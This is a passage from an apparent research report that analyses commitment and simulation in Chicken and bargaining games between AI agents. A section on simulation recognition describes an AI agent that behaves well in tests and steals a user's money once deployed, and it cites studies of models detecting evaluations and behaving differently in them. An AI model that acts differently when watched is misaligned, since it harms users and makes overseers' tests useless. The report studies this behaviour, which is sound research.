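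An equilibrium of the original game survives if the cost of simulation is at least as high as the value of information in that equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, neither player randomises, so the simulator already knows what the other will do and the value of information is zero. Every pure equilibrium of the original game therefore survives unless simulation is subsidised, and lowering the cost, even to zero, can't eliminate an unwanted one.

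### Who benefits from simulation

The saver's problem is what Kovařík and colleagues call a generalised trust game, in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit to an action. They prove that, barring certain ties between payoffs, simulation always creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

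Chicken is not a game of this kind. If Alice could commit to being firm, her counterpart would get −1, which is less than the 0 it gets in the equilibrium where she yields. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether simulation would help either of them, and simulation can have very different effects in games outside this class.

Sometimes only the simulator benefits. Suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10, and the simulated player pays the simulator one unit if the numbers match and receives one unit if they don't. A simulator that guesses wins one round in ten and loses 0.8 units per round on average. If it can simulate the other player for free, it wins every round. More generally, when one player's gain is always the other's loss, the option to simulate never hurts the simulator or helps the simulated player.

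In another of their examples, the option to simulate hurts the simulator. When neither player can see the other's choice, the simulator gets 2 and the simulated player gets 1. The simulated player has another action that would give her 2 and the simulator 1 if the simulator saw it and responded as well as it could. She would never take this action unseen, because her usual action would then be better for her whatever the simulator did. Free simulation creates a second equilibrium in which she takes it because she expects the simulator to look. The simulator then gets 1 instead of 2, even though it could choose not to look. The option to look also hurts the follower in the two-firm game, who gets 6 if he can't observe the leader but averages only 2.1 in the mixed equilibrium where looking costs him 0.1.

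Simulation can also harm both players. Two people could start a business together and earn 100 each, with the first locking the profits behind a four-letter password. The second could take all 200 by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to prison. So they start the business, and he doesn't try to steal. If he could cheaply simulate the first person's choice of password, he would take the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so each would miss out on 100.

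In some games, both players even want simulation to be possible but expensive. Suppose the simulated player can choose between this joint business and a guessing game rigged in her favour, and either player can walk out. If simulation is impossible, the simulator walks out because she would choose the rigged game. If it is free, she walks out because the simulator would steal the password. If it costs 101, simulating isn't worthwhile just to steal 100, but it would be if she were likely to choose the rigged game. There is then an equilibrium in which the simulator simulates a quarter of the time and she nearly always chooses the business. The simulator averages about 100 and she averages 75, while both would get nothing if simulation were free or impossible.

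Kovařík and colleagues also show that it is computationally hard, in general, to tell whether simulation will benefit both players. We therefore have to solve Chicken itself to learn how simulation affects a commitment in that game.

### Chicken when simulation has a price

The following solution is original to this report. It applies the model of Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer to Alice and her counterpart, at first without any crazy counterparts. As before, the counterpart's payoff comes first.

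| | Alice is firm | Alice is yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart dares | −10, −10 | 0, −1 |
| Counterpart swerves | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Counterpart simulates | −1 − *c*, 0 | −*c*, −1 |

For any cost between 0 and 0.9, the game has three kinds of equilibrium.

| What the counterpart does | Chance that Alice is firm | Counterpart's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | 0 | 0 | −1 |
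| Swerves without simulating | At least 1 − *c* | −1 | 0 |
| Simulates 9 times in 10, otherwise dares | *c*/9 | −10*c*/9 | −1 |

The outcome in which the counterpart dares and Alice yields is a pure equilibrium of the original game, so it remains an equilibrium however easy simulation becomes.

If the counterpart swerves without simulating, Alice gets 0 whether or not she is firm, so she need not always be firm. But the counterpart will keep swerving without simulating only while the probability that she is not firm is no greater than the payoff it would lose by simulating. If simulating lowers its payoff by 0.45, she must be firm at least 55 percent of the time. If simulating lowers it by 0.09, she must be firm at least 91 percent of the time. If the counterpart could not simulate her, 10 percent would be enough. When simulating lowers the counterpart's payoff only slightly, Alice can therefore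 still win by usually being firm, but not by mostly bluffing.

The remaining equilibrium exists only because the counterpart can simulate Alice. Being firm earns her one unit more than her other policy if the counterpart simulates her, and nine units less if it dares without simulating. The two policies are therefore equally good for her if the counterpart simulates nine times as often as it dares without simulating. The general formula in the 2023 paper gives the same rate. The counterpart is again indifferent between simulating and daring if Alice is firm with probability *c*/9.

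This undermines the earlier assumption that the reading rate is fixed, because counterparts in this equilibrium choose whether to read Alice. With no crazy counterparts, firmness is better for her than yielding only if more than 90 percent of counterparts read her, and here they read her exactly 90 percent of the time. She averages −1, the same as if she always yielded. The counterpart does worse than it would by daring against an Alice who always yields, so neither has any reason to prefer this equilibrium to the one where she yields and it dares.

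When the programmer's price fell, the company's AI became more reliable, but cheaper simulation makes Alice firm less often. If the cost of simulating her falls from 0.45 to 0.09, she is firm 1 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The effects are opposite because the company normally cooperates and Alice normally yields, and cheaper simulation makes exceptions rarer in both cases.

Alice's payoff in each kind of equilibrium is the same at every cost between 0 and 0.9, so a lower cost in this range can help her only by leading the players to a different equilibrium.

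### Crazy counterparts make simulation more important

Now suppose that 5 percent of counterparts are crazy. If every normal counterpart swerved without simulating, Alice would yield to avoid crashing into the crazy ones, so that behavior is no longer part of any equilibrium.

If the simulation cost *c* is less than 0.9, another equilibrium takes their place. Being firm loses Alice nine units against each crazy counterpart, or 0.45 on average across all counterparts, and gains her one unit against each normal counterpart that simulates her. The loss and gain balance if 45 percent of all counterparts, or about 47 percent of the normal ones, simulate her. The other normal counterparts swerve without simulating. Normal counterparts are indifferent between simulating and swerving blind if Alice is firm with probability 1 − *c*.

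Alice averages −0.5 in this equilibrium, the same as she would get by being firm if every normal counterpart could simulate her for free. Her commitment keeps its full value even though only about half of them simulate her. Lowering the cost of simulation from 0.45 to 0.09 makes her firm 91 percent of the time instead of 55 percent, but again doesn't change her payoff.

If simulating lowers a counterpart's payoff by more than 0.9, no normal counterpart simulates. In the only equilibrium, Alice then yields and every counterpart dares, which gives her −1. So when some counterparts are crazy, Alice can do better than yielding only if the loss from simulating is small enough for normal counterparts to simulate. This supports the conjecture more strongly than anything in the game without crazy counterparts, where her preferred outcome is an equilibrium however large that loss is.

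The two less favourable equilibria also exist when *c* is below 0.9. In one, Alice yields and every counterpart dares. In the other, normal counterparts simulate about 95 percent of the time and otherwise dare, while Alice is firm with probability *c*/9. Alice gets −1 in both equilibria. A value of *c* below 0.9 therefore makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Subsidies and free simulation

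If simulation is subsidized (*c* is negative) and there are no crazy counterparts, the counterpart does better by simulating than by daring or swerving blind, whichever policy Alice has chosen. Alice can rely on being simulated, so she is firm and gets 0. If a share *p* of counterparts are crazy, and *p* is less than a tenth, she can still rely on the others to simulate her and is still firm, but she averages −10*p*.

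Kovařík and colleagues observe that in games like Chicken, subsidizing simulation removes the pure equilibrium that the simulator prefers. This hurts the simulator if Alice, the simulated player, would otherwise have yielded, because the simulator now has to swerve when it could have dared. If Alice would have won anyway, the simulator loses nothing and keeps the subsidy.

When simulating costs exactly zero, it is never worse than daring or swerving blind and is sometimes better, so those two actions are weakly dominated. If we assume that players don't use weakly dominated actions, the counterpart simulates and Alice is firm, as they do when simulation is subsidized. Without that assumption, there are still equilibria in which Alice yields and the counterpart dares blind at least a tenth of the time.

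One argument for the assumption is that players sometimes make mistakes. Suppose Alice means to yield but has a one in a thousand chance of being firm by accident. Free simulation is then strictly better than daring without simulating, because it avoids the occasional crash. The 2023 paper proves more generally that if the simulator has no single action that is best against everything, then in every equilibrium that survives small mistakes, the simulator simulates with certainty when simulation is free.

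The argument fails if simulating Alice reduces the counterpart's payoff at all. If Alice has a one in a thousand chance of standing firm, detecting this is worth only 0.009 units to the counterpart, so a counterpart that would lose 0.01 units by simulating her still dares without doing so. However small the loss from simulating, daring without simulating remains the best response when Alice yields, provided her mistakes are rare enough.

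Kovařík and colleagues (2024) doubt that an agent could bring the cost of simulating it down to zero in practice by paying others to do it. Even if the agent also made itself as simple as possible, the simulator would be tempted to do a less thorough job and keep some of the money. Kovařík and colleagues also show that if simulation reveals only the probability of each action, and not the action the agent will take, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium whenever simulation has a positive cost.

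### What decides which equilibrium the players reach

The two main outcomes in Chicken can't be ranked by efficiency. Alice and her counterpart each prefer the one in which the other swerves, so moving from either outcome to the other makes one of them worse off. The 2024 paper largely leaves this problem of equilibrium selection aside. Joint simulation wouldn't necessarily solve it either. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) finds that when AI agents can jointly simulate their own situation, including further simulations inside it, the game has the properties of a repeated game, and repeated games often have many equilibria.

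Expectations seem more promising, and cheaper simulation changes how strongly they must favour Alice. Suppose there is a large population of agents like her, some firm and some yielding, and no crazy counterparts. Counterparts know the current share of firm agents and respond optimally, while the agents slowly move towards whichever policy has been earning more.

If the share of firm agents is below *c*/9, counterparts dare without simulating, so firm agents crash and die out. If the share is above *c*/9, counterparts either simulate or swerve without simulating. Those that simulate swerve against firm agents and dare against the others, so firm agents spread until their share reaches 1 − *c* and simulation is no longer worthwhile. The equilibrium in which counterparts mix simulation with daring is therefore a tipping point, and a population is unlikely to stay there.

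When simulation costs 0.45, firmness spreads only if at least 5 percent of agents start out firm, but about 1 percent is enough when it costs 0.09. Easier simulation lets a much smaller group of firm agents establish a reputation for everyone like them.

Simulation also helps to keep that reputation in place. When all counterparts swerve without simulating, yielding agents do as well as firm ones, so nothing stops the share of firm agents from drifting down. A few crazy counterparts would make the share fall steadily, because only firm agents crash into them. Without simulation, normal counterparts would keep swerving until the share fell to 10 percent and then start to dare, and firm agents would disappear. If simulation costs 0.09, normal counterparts start simulating as soon as the share falls below 91 percent, and firm agents again do better than yielding ones.

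These results depend on how players adjust, and theorists disagree about which equilibrium players reach when a follower sees only a noisy report of the leader's move. Also, if nobody in a population is firm, counterparts have no reason to start looking at their policies, however little effort it takes.

In a single encounter, there may be no population to learn from. The counterpart's initial belief must then come from another source, such as a convention about who gives way, its experience of other games, or what it knows about who built Alice and why. If it thinks there is only a half percent chance that she is firm, it will dare without simulating her, even when simulation lowers its payoff by just 0.09. If she is in fact firm, they will crash, even though simulating her would have lowered the counterpart's payoff by less than a hundredth as much as the crash does.

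## Can the simulated policy differ from the one that acts?

So far, simulating Alice has revealed exactly what she would do. In practice, a counterpart simulates a copy of her, and the agent it later meets may behave differently. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues list several ways this could happen. The party being simulated might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it, or the agent might notice it is in a simulation. Their 2024 paper adds that an agent may base its choice on a random event that nobody can predict.

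### Fake code

Suppose Alice follows the yielding policy but gives her counterpart the code of the firm one. The counterpart simulates the firm code and swerves, so Alice wins. If she meets a crazy counterpart, she gives way and loses only one unit. With 5 percent of counterparts crazy, she averages −0.05, while an agent that actually follows the firm policy averages −0.5.

Faking commitment therefore does better than committing as long as counterparts believe the code they see. In Chicken, swerving remains their best response while at least one in ten of the agents showing firm code is really firm. Below that share they dare, and showing the code helps Alice no more than saying "I'm firm".

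The counterpart needs evidence that the code it has read is the code that will act. Alice could have a third party they both trust run the code and carry out the action it outputs. She could also post a deposit that she forfeits if her action differs from the code's output, but like a fine on swerving, the deposit would have to exceed nine units. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic mechanisms can support such commitments but introduce their own security and integrity risks.

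Being closed-minded doesn't help Alice here. "Dare whatever happens" takes one line to write, so it is about the easiest policy to fake.

### Code that changes after inspection

Alice might instead show her real code and replace it later. If the code is written to replace itself, a thorough simulation will reveal this. But it can't reveal a replacement made by someone else, such as a company that updates its agent the night before a negotiation. The counterpart could inspect the code at the last moment, or insist on a machine that locks the code until the encounter is over.

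An open-minded Alice can also change without anyone editing her code. If the counterpart copies her on Monday and something she reads on Wednesday gives her a new idea, the copy will still respond to a dare by daring, but the real Alice might swerve when they meet on Friday. To predict her, the counterpart would have to copy her again or give the copy the same thing to read.

A copy of a closed-minded Alice doesn't go out of date like this, because nothing she reads changes her plan. This is a clear advantage, but it only rules out changes of mind. Her owner can still replace her. She could also have planned from the start to show firm code on Monday and install yielding code on Tuesday, and she would keep to that plan because she is closed-minded.

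### An agent that recognises a simulation

If Alice can tell when she is being simulated, she can dare in the simulation and swerve in reality. This has the same effect as fake code, even though her code is genuine.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example of an agent that can't tell whether it is being simulated. An AI agent looks after a user's money and gets 1 if it invests the money or 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation, and if it steals there, she doesn't deploy it and it gets nothing. If it steals with probability *x* in each run, it expects (1 − *x*)(1 + 2*x*). This is highest when *x* is 1/4, where it equals 9/8, so the agent still does best by sometimes stealing. With a second simulation, it expects (1 − *x*)²(1 + 2*x*), which is highest when *x* is zero, so it does best by never stealing. But an agent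 that recognised the simulations could invest the money in any number of them, then steal it once deployed and get 3.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) finds two benefits of repeated testing in problems of this kind. An agent that misbehaves with some fixed probability becomes exponentially less likely to escape notice as the number of tests grows, and even a badly disposed agent has a reason to behave well most of the time. Both benefits disappear if the agent knows which runs are tests.

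If Alice doesn't know whether she is in a simulation, she can have a reason to be firm even without being updateless. If she sees a dare in a simulation, daring back gets her 0 in the real game, and swerving gets her −1 at best. If the dare is real, daring back leaves her nine units worse off than swerving. She therefore does better to dare back if she thinks she is more than 90 percent likely to be in a simulation. If 5 percent of counterparts are crazy and each normal one simulates her once before deciding, then 95 percent of the dares that a firm Alice sees are simulated. She would lose this reason to be firm if she learned to tell simulated dares from real ones.

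AI models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to classify transcripts as one or the other. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat these scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

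Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. But it mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

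In Chicken, a simulated dare can fail to persuade the counterpart even if only a minority of yielding agents would fake one. Suppose the counterpart thinks there is a 3 percent chance that Alice is firm, and that half of all yielding agents would recognise a simulation and dare in it. If it simulates her and she dares, its estimate rises only to about 6 percent, so it still dares, and they crash if she really is firm. A simulated dare would persuade it to swerve only if fewer than about 28 percent of yielding agents would fake one. A simulated swerve is still convincing, since Alice gains nothing by pretending to yield.

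The counterpart could avoid the problem by reading Alice's code instead of running it. If it has access to a model's internals, it may also be able to suppress the model's recognition that it is being simulated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

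Closed-mindedness helps if the rule is short enough for the counterpart to see that it contains no check for simulations. It also prevents one kind of mismatch, in which an open-minded Alice notices something odd in a simulation, thinks for the first time that she might be in one, and revises her plan. A closed-minded Alice would ignore the idea. But if she had thought of simulations beforehand, her fixed plan could still be to dare in simulations and swerve everywhere else.

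### Private randomness

Suppose an agent's choice depends on a random device that nobody else can predict. Someone who simulates the agent can then learn how likely each action is, but not which one it will take. Kovařík and colleagues call this mixed-strategy simulation in their 2024 paper.

In the main example, a lender has to decide whether to trust a borrower's robot with $100,000. She can pay $2,000 to analyse the robot before deciding. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with the lender's listed first.

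| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lender trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Lender trusts partly | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Lender walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose for now that she can only trust the robot fully or walk out. If the analysis revealed what the robot would actually do, there would be an equilibrium in which she averages 17.6 and the borrower averages 20.

If the analysis reveals only probabilities, that equilibrium no longer holds. A borrower who plans to submit a robot that always cooperates could instead submit one that cooperates 99 percent of the time. A lender who analyses this robot still expects 18.8 from trusting it, so she trusts it. The borrower can then lower the rate further. At 85 percent, she expects 2 from trusting the robot, which just covers the cost of the analysis. But she has already paid for the analysis by the time she decides, so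 she will trust any robot that cooperates at least five times in six (about 83.3 percent), the rate at which her expected gain from trusting it is zero.

The borrower does better with this robot than with a more reliable one, whether the lender analyses it or trusts it blindly. The lender can foresee this, so she won't pay $2,000 for an analysis that can't earn her anything. But if she trusts blindly, the borrower's best robot is one that always defects. In the only equilibrium, she walks out and both get nothing.

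Now suppose she can also trust the robot partly, for example by secretly registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. The robot can't tell whether she trusts it fully or partly. Full trust is better for her only if the robot cooperates at least 15 times in 17 (about 88.2 percent). If the borrower set the rate just below that, she would switch to partial trust and his average would fall from about 29 to about 12, so he goes no lower. At that rate she expects about 5.9 from trusting the robot, enough to make an analysis worth paying for.

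In the resulting equilibrium, with the payoffs in the table, the borrower usually submits this robot but 8 percent of the time submits one that always defects. The lender analyses the robot about 31 percent of the time and otherwise partly trusts it without analysing it. The lender averages about $3,400 and the borrower about $17,200. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps in the same way in a broader class of games with degrees of trust. Their result requires that the borrower gain enough from full trust and that partial trust offer the lender a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust.

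### Does this happen in Chicken?

The 2024 paper also proves that when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never chooses a response if another would be better for both players.

The theorem doesn't cover Alice, even though she sees her counterpart's move first. After a dare, both players do better if she swerves than if she dares back, so the theorem's assumption excludes daring back, and with it the firm policy. The theorem's conclusion still holds in Chicken, because neither player can ever get more than 0 and each already gets 0 in one of the original equilibria. No new equilibrium could therefore be better for both. This leaves open whether simulation helps Alice.

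If counterparts can read her probabilities without effort, private randomness helps her a great deal. She needs to answer a dare with a dare only slightly more than 10 percent of the time to make normal counterparts swerve. Against a crazy one, she then averages about −1.9 instead of −10. With 5 percent of counterparts crazy, her overall average is about −0.1, compared with −0.5 if she always dares. This policy beats yielding until about 53 percent of counterparts are crazy, whereas always daring stops beating it at 10 percent.

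If simulating her lowers the counterpart's payoff even slightly, private randomness hurts her instead. Because some counterparts are crazy, she wants to dare as rarely as she can, so, like the borrower, she goes down to the limit, which is 10 percent. At that rate the counterpart averages −1 whether it dares or swerves, so it gains nothing by simulating her and stops. She then has no reason to dare at all. With private randomness, the only equilibrium is for her to swerve and every counterpart to dare, which gives her −1, whereas she could average −0.5 when simulation revealed her actual choice.

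Alice would therefore gain by giving up her random device where counterparts can see her do it, or by letting them supply the random numbers. Committing to a plan she can't change helps only if she does so before it occurs to her to randomise, since otherwise the plan could already include a coin toss.

### The price of being readable

An agent that lets others simulate it may reveal more than it wants to. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) give a password example in which two people don't start a profitable business because one could easily simulate the other and steal their share. They also mention that a simulated party may want to protect trade secrets.

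Private randomness helps protect a password, because someone who can read only probabilities can't discover a randomly generated one. The 2024 paper combines the password problem with the partial-trust game and shows that both players gain if simulation reveals only probabilities. If it reveals actual choices, both end up worse off than with no simulation. An agent that gives up randomness to make its threats readable may therefore still need some to generate its passwords.

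In bargaining, agents often want to keep secret how much they would pay. If Schelling's house buyer has a fixed rule to refuse anything above $16,000, his code needn't include the fact that the house is worth $20,000 to him. If he is open-minded, he needs that figure to revise his plan, and a seller who reads his code could find it. A closed-minded policy may therefore be safer to disclose as well as easier to simulate. Alternatively, an AI system could inspect the code, report only how the buyer responds to a high price, and forget the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI systems could credibly commit to erasing private information in this way, which people can't reliably do.

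The 2024 paper assumes that neither player controls the cost of simulation. But Kovařík and colleagues remark that a robot's owner might make the robot easier to understand if he wants others to trust it, and might obscure its design if his relationship with them is fully adversarial. Macé and colleagues suggest something similar, although Alice wants her counterpart to believe a threat. If every firm agent made itself readable, counterparts could assume that an unreadable one would yield. But a firm agent may also refuse inspection to protect its secrets, which makes that inference less safe.

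## How does commitment change who gets what?

In Chicken, Alice either wins or gives way. In most bargaining she also has to decide how much to ask for, and committing to ask for too much can leave her with nothing.

Economists often study this problem with the Nash demand game, which John Nash used in 1953. Two players have 100 units to share, and each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

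Any two demands that add up to 100 form an equilibrium. If the counterpart asks for 30, Alice does best to ask for 70, and if she asks for 70, the counterpart does best to ask for 30. Both demanding everything is also an equilibrium, since neither can then gain by asking for less.

A known commitment can determine which of these outcomes the players reach. Suppose Alice binds herself to demand 90, and the counterpart finds out before it chooses. The counterpart can then get either 10 or nothing, so it demands 10. But if the counterpart has also already bound itself to demand 90, the demands add up to 180 and neither player can lower its demand. Both get nothing, even if they fully understand each other's commitments.

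### How the reading rate affects a demand

In Chicken, Alice risked nine units to gain one by holding firm, so this was worthwhile only if at least 90 percent of her counterparts read her policy. When she divides a surplus, the percentage who must read it depends on how much she demands.

In an illustrative case, Alice and each counterpart are dividing 100 units. Counterparts that have read her policy accept whatever she leaves them, and the others ask for 50. If Alice also asks for 50, she always gets it. If she commits to a larger demand *x*, she gets it only from counterparts that have read her policy, so she averages *rx*, where *r* is the fraction of counterparts that have read it. This is more than 50 only if *x* is greater than 50/*r*.

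If 80% of counterparts read her, she has to demand more than 62.5 to average more than the 50 she would get by asking for half. A demand of 60 would average only 48, while a demand of 90 would average 72. If half of counterparts or fewer read her, no demand above 50 is worthwhile.

On these assumptions, Alice should demand almost everything if most counterparts read her policy. But some readers may prefer nothing to an unfair share. Suppose no reader rejects a demand of 50, and each unit she demands above that raises the percentage of readers who reject by a fixed number of points.

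| Rise in rejections per extra unit | Best demand above 50 | Alice's average at *r* = 0.8 | Reading rate needed to beat 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 points | 100 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 1 point | 75 | 45 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 points | 58 | 41 | 0.98 |

If the share of readers who reject Alice's demand rises by one percentage point for each unit she demands above 50, her best demand above 50 is 75, which a quarter of readers reject. At a reading rate of 0.8, demanding 75 earns her 45 on average, so she should ask for 50 instead. If she became easier to simulate and the rate rose to 0.95, demanding 75 would earn her about 53 on average. If rejections rise by two percentage points per unit, no demand above 50 is worthwhile, even when everybody reads her.

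The reading rate only affects whether she should demand more than 50. It doesn't affect which demand above 50 is best, because every such demand clashes with counterparts that haven't read her. That choice depends on what readers will accept.

Chlaß and Miettinen note that responders in ultimatum games are very likely to reject offers of a fifth or less. Alice leaves a fifth when she demands 80 of the 100 units. If 60 percent of readers rejected that demand, and the rejection rate rose steadily from zero at a demand of 50, it would rise by two percentage points for each extra unit demanded.

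In one experiment, 288 students bargained over 12 euros for sixteen rounds, with a new partner each round. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got two euros and the responder got nothing. A responder who could commit in advance should therefore have demanded ten euros, leaving the proposer with the two they would have had anyway. Responders demanded about 6.4 euros on average, and none demanded ten.

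Proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game claimed ten euros or more 39 times, so the students did not simply dislike asking for a lot. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the difference. A responder who commits takes options away from the proposer, and may expect the proposer to resent it. Responders' modest demands worked well, since nearly every pair in the two games with commitment reached agreement in the later rounds.

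An agent that reads Alice's policy and rejects her unfair demand resembles a crazy counterpart in Chicken, since it refuses even though it knows she can't back down. Making her policy easier to simulate won't change its response, because it already knows what the policy demands and rejects it.

The illustration also assumes that counterparts who haven't read Alice's policy ask for half. If they have come to expect firm demands of 70 from agents like her, they may ask for only 30, and she still gets 70.

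### Commitments that fail or collide

So far Alice has been able to commit with certainty. Schelling recognised that many commitments are less certain than this, and in 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford turned the idea into a formal model. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes the model, in which both players announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. If neither backs down, there is no deal.

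In Crawford's model, simulation could reveal a player's cost of backing down. A counterpart would give way if it learned that Alice's cost was prohibitive, and hold out if it learned that her cost was low. But the model is better at explaining why bargaining breaks down than at predicting shares. Tatur points out in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that Crawford takes as given how the players will divide the surplus if both back down, and that the outcome approaches that division as their power to commit disappears.

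Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen extended this work in 2008 by assuming that commitments succeed only some of the time. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, the extended model has a single equilibrium, in which both players try to commit to taking everything.

Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds half the time, and a player whose attempt fails is free to compromise. If neither player is committed, they split the 100 units equally. If only one player is committed, that player takes everything.

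| | Counterpart attempts | Counterpart waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice attempts | 37.5 | 75 |
| Alice waits | 25 | 50 |

The table shows Alice's average share. Trying to commit is better for her whatever the counterpart does, and the same is true for the counterpart. So both try, and a quarter of their encounters end in deadlock. If neither had tried, they would have averaged 50 each.

If commitments never failed and Alice's counterpart was sure to commit to demanding everything, she would get nothing whether or not she attempted a commitment herself. Even a small loss from attempting one would then deter her. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* adds that the clash between commitments may be unavoidable when attempts can fail and players can make them only before negotiations start.

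If Alice's attempt to commit fails, she can still compromise. But if it succeeds and the counterpart hasn't noticed, she is bound to a demand that the counterpart doesn't know it must meet. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model includes only the chance that the attempt fails, so it has no obvious way to represent how easy Alice is to simulate.

### Why a bigger demand can weaken a player

Dutta changes Crawford's model so that both players know from the start the penalty for backing down, which grows with the amount a player concedes.

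Suppose each player loses one unit for every unit it concedes, and Alice demands 90. The counterpart can respond by demanding 21, which makes the demands overlap by 11. If the counterpart then backed down, it would get the 10 units Alice had left it but lose 11 for conceding, so it would prefer no deal. If Alice backed down, she would get 79 and lose 11, leaving her with 68, so she backs down.

Alice demanded so much that the counterpart had almost nothing to gain by accepting, which made its own small demand credible. If she had asked for 60, the counterpart could not have made a credible demand that she would accept, because any demand large enough to keep it from giving in would also have kept her from giving in.

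With these costs, the pure-strategy equilibria give each player between a third and two thirds of the surplus. If players instead lost ten units for each unit they conceded, the range would shrink to between about 48 and 52 percent. As the costs grow without limit, only one division remains, in which each player's share is proportional to their cost per unit conceded. If Alice's cost stays twice her counterpart's as both grow, she gets two thirds.

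*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) extends the idea to bargaining with no fixed end. The players either agree at once or make incompatible demands, and one of them later drops their demand at a loss.

Being simulated can't improve Alice's position in Dutta's two-stage game with known costs, because the counterpart can already predict her. A higher cost of backing down would help her by strengthening her commitment, not by making her easier to predict.

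### When commitments rarely hold

Tatur considers commitments that usually turn out not to bind. In May 2015, the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour issues. In July he agreed to pension cuts and labour reforms in return for an €86 billion rescue package. Most observers had doubted that Greece would keep to these positions, but a weak commitment may still influence the final deal.

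In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and can try to commit to it. Each can see that the other has tried, but not whether the attempt worked. If the prices are incompatible, a committed player must insist, and an uncommitted player can insist or compromise. If both compromise, they settle on a price in between. If both insist, there is no trade.

When commitment is unlikely enough, both players try to commit to slightly incompatible demands, then compromise unless they are bound. Suppose two players with equal haggling skills are dividing 100 units, and each has a 2 percent chance of being bound. Both demand 51. A player that is not bound gets 49.98 on average whether it compromises or insists, so it is willing to compromise. If the other player demanded more than 51, the unbound player would prefer to insist. The players deadlock only when both are bound, which happens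 once in 2,500 encounters.

As both chances shrink towards zero, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the players' gains, each raised to a power that represents that player's bargaining strength. If the players care only about their average gains, their shares are proportional to these powers.

In Tatur's model, each player's bargaining power depends on how often their attempts to commit succeed relative to the other player's. If Alice's attempts succeed three times as often as her counterpart's, and they haggle equally well, she gets three quarters of the surplus in the limit. This holds even if her attempts succeed only three times in a million and her counterpart's once in a million.

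Haggling skill has the opposite effect. A player that expects to do well out of a compromise is more willing to accept one, and the other player can exploit this by demanding more at the start.

Tatur also considers commitments that a player can break at a cost. As long as the cost is sometimes prohibitive, raising it doesn't affect the shares in the main type of equilibrium, which depend on how often an attempt to commit binds the player at all. This version may also have equilibria in which only one player tries to commit. That player's share approaches zero as the chance of being bound does.

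A closed-minded Alice might do well here if her commitments held more often than an open-minded agent's, but she would benefit from being committed, not from being easy to simulate. In the basic model, her counterpart never learns whether her attempt to commit has worked, and this doubt keeps her demand modest. If simulation could show that she was committed, an uncommitted counterpart would accept even a very small share, so she could demand much more.

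Commitments may also lapse after a while, as an open-minded agent's might when it thinks of something new. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that lapse at random, after which players can renew them. The players start with incompatible demands and agree only once one player's commitment has lapsed. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

### Passing for stubborn

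A player that isn't committed can still benefit if the other player thinks it might be. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published a model of this in 2000, which Wolitzky (2024) describes in the MIT lecture *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type that always insists on a fixed share. An ordinary player can imitate the stubborn type and hope that the other gives way first, though both would rather have their share sooner.

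The longer Alice holds out, the more likely it seems that she is stubborn. An ordinary Alice has to give way at a certain rate to keep her counterpart willing to wait, and the counterpart has to do the same for her. In equilibrium, both must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn. If one player's reputation would grow too slowly for this, that player has to give way with some probability at the start.

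Alice is more likely to win this contest if she is more patient, if the counterpart initially thought her more likely to be stubborn, or if she demands less. A modest demand gives the counterpart more to lose by waiting, so it will hold out only if it thinks she is quite likely to give way soon. Each moment she doesn't give way is then stronger evidence that she never will.

Suppose Alice demands 60 of 100 units and the counterpart demands 70. They are equally patient, and each starts with a 1 percent chance of being stubborn. The formulas in Wolitzky's lecture imply that the counterpart concedes immediately about 68 percent of the time. To offset its larger demand, it would need to start with about a 3.2 percent chance of being stubborn.

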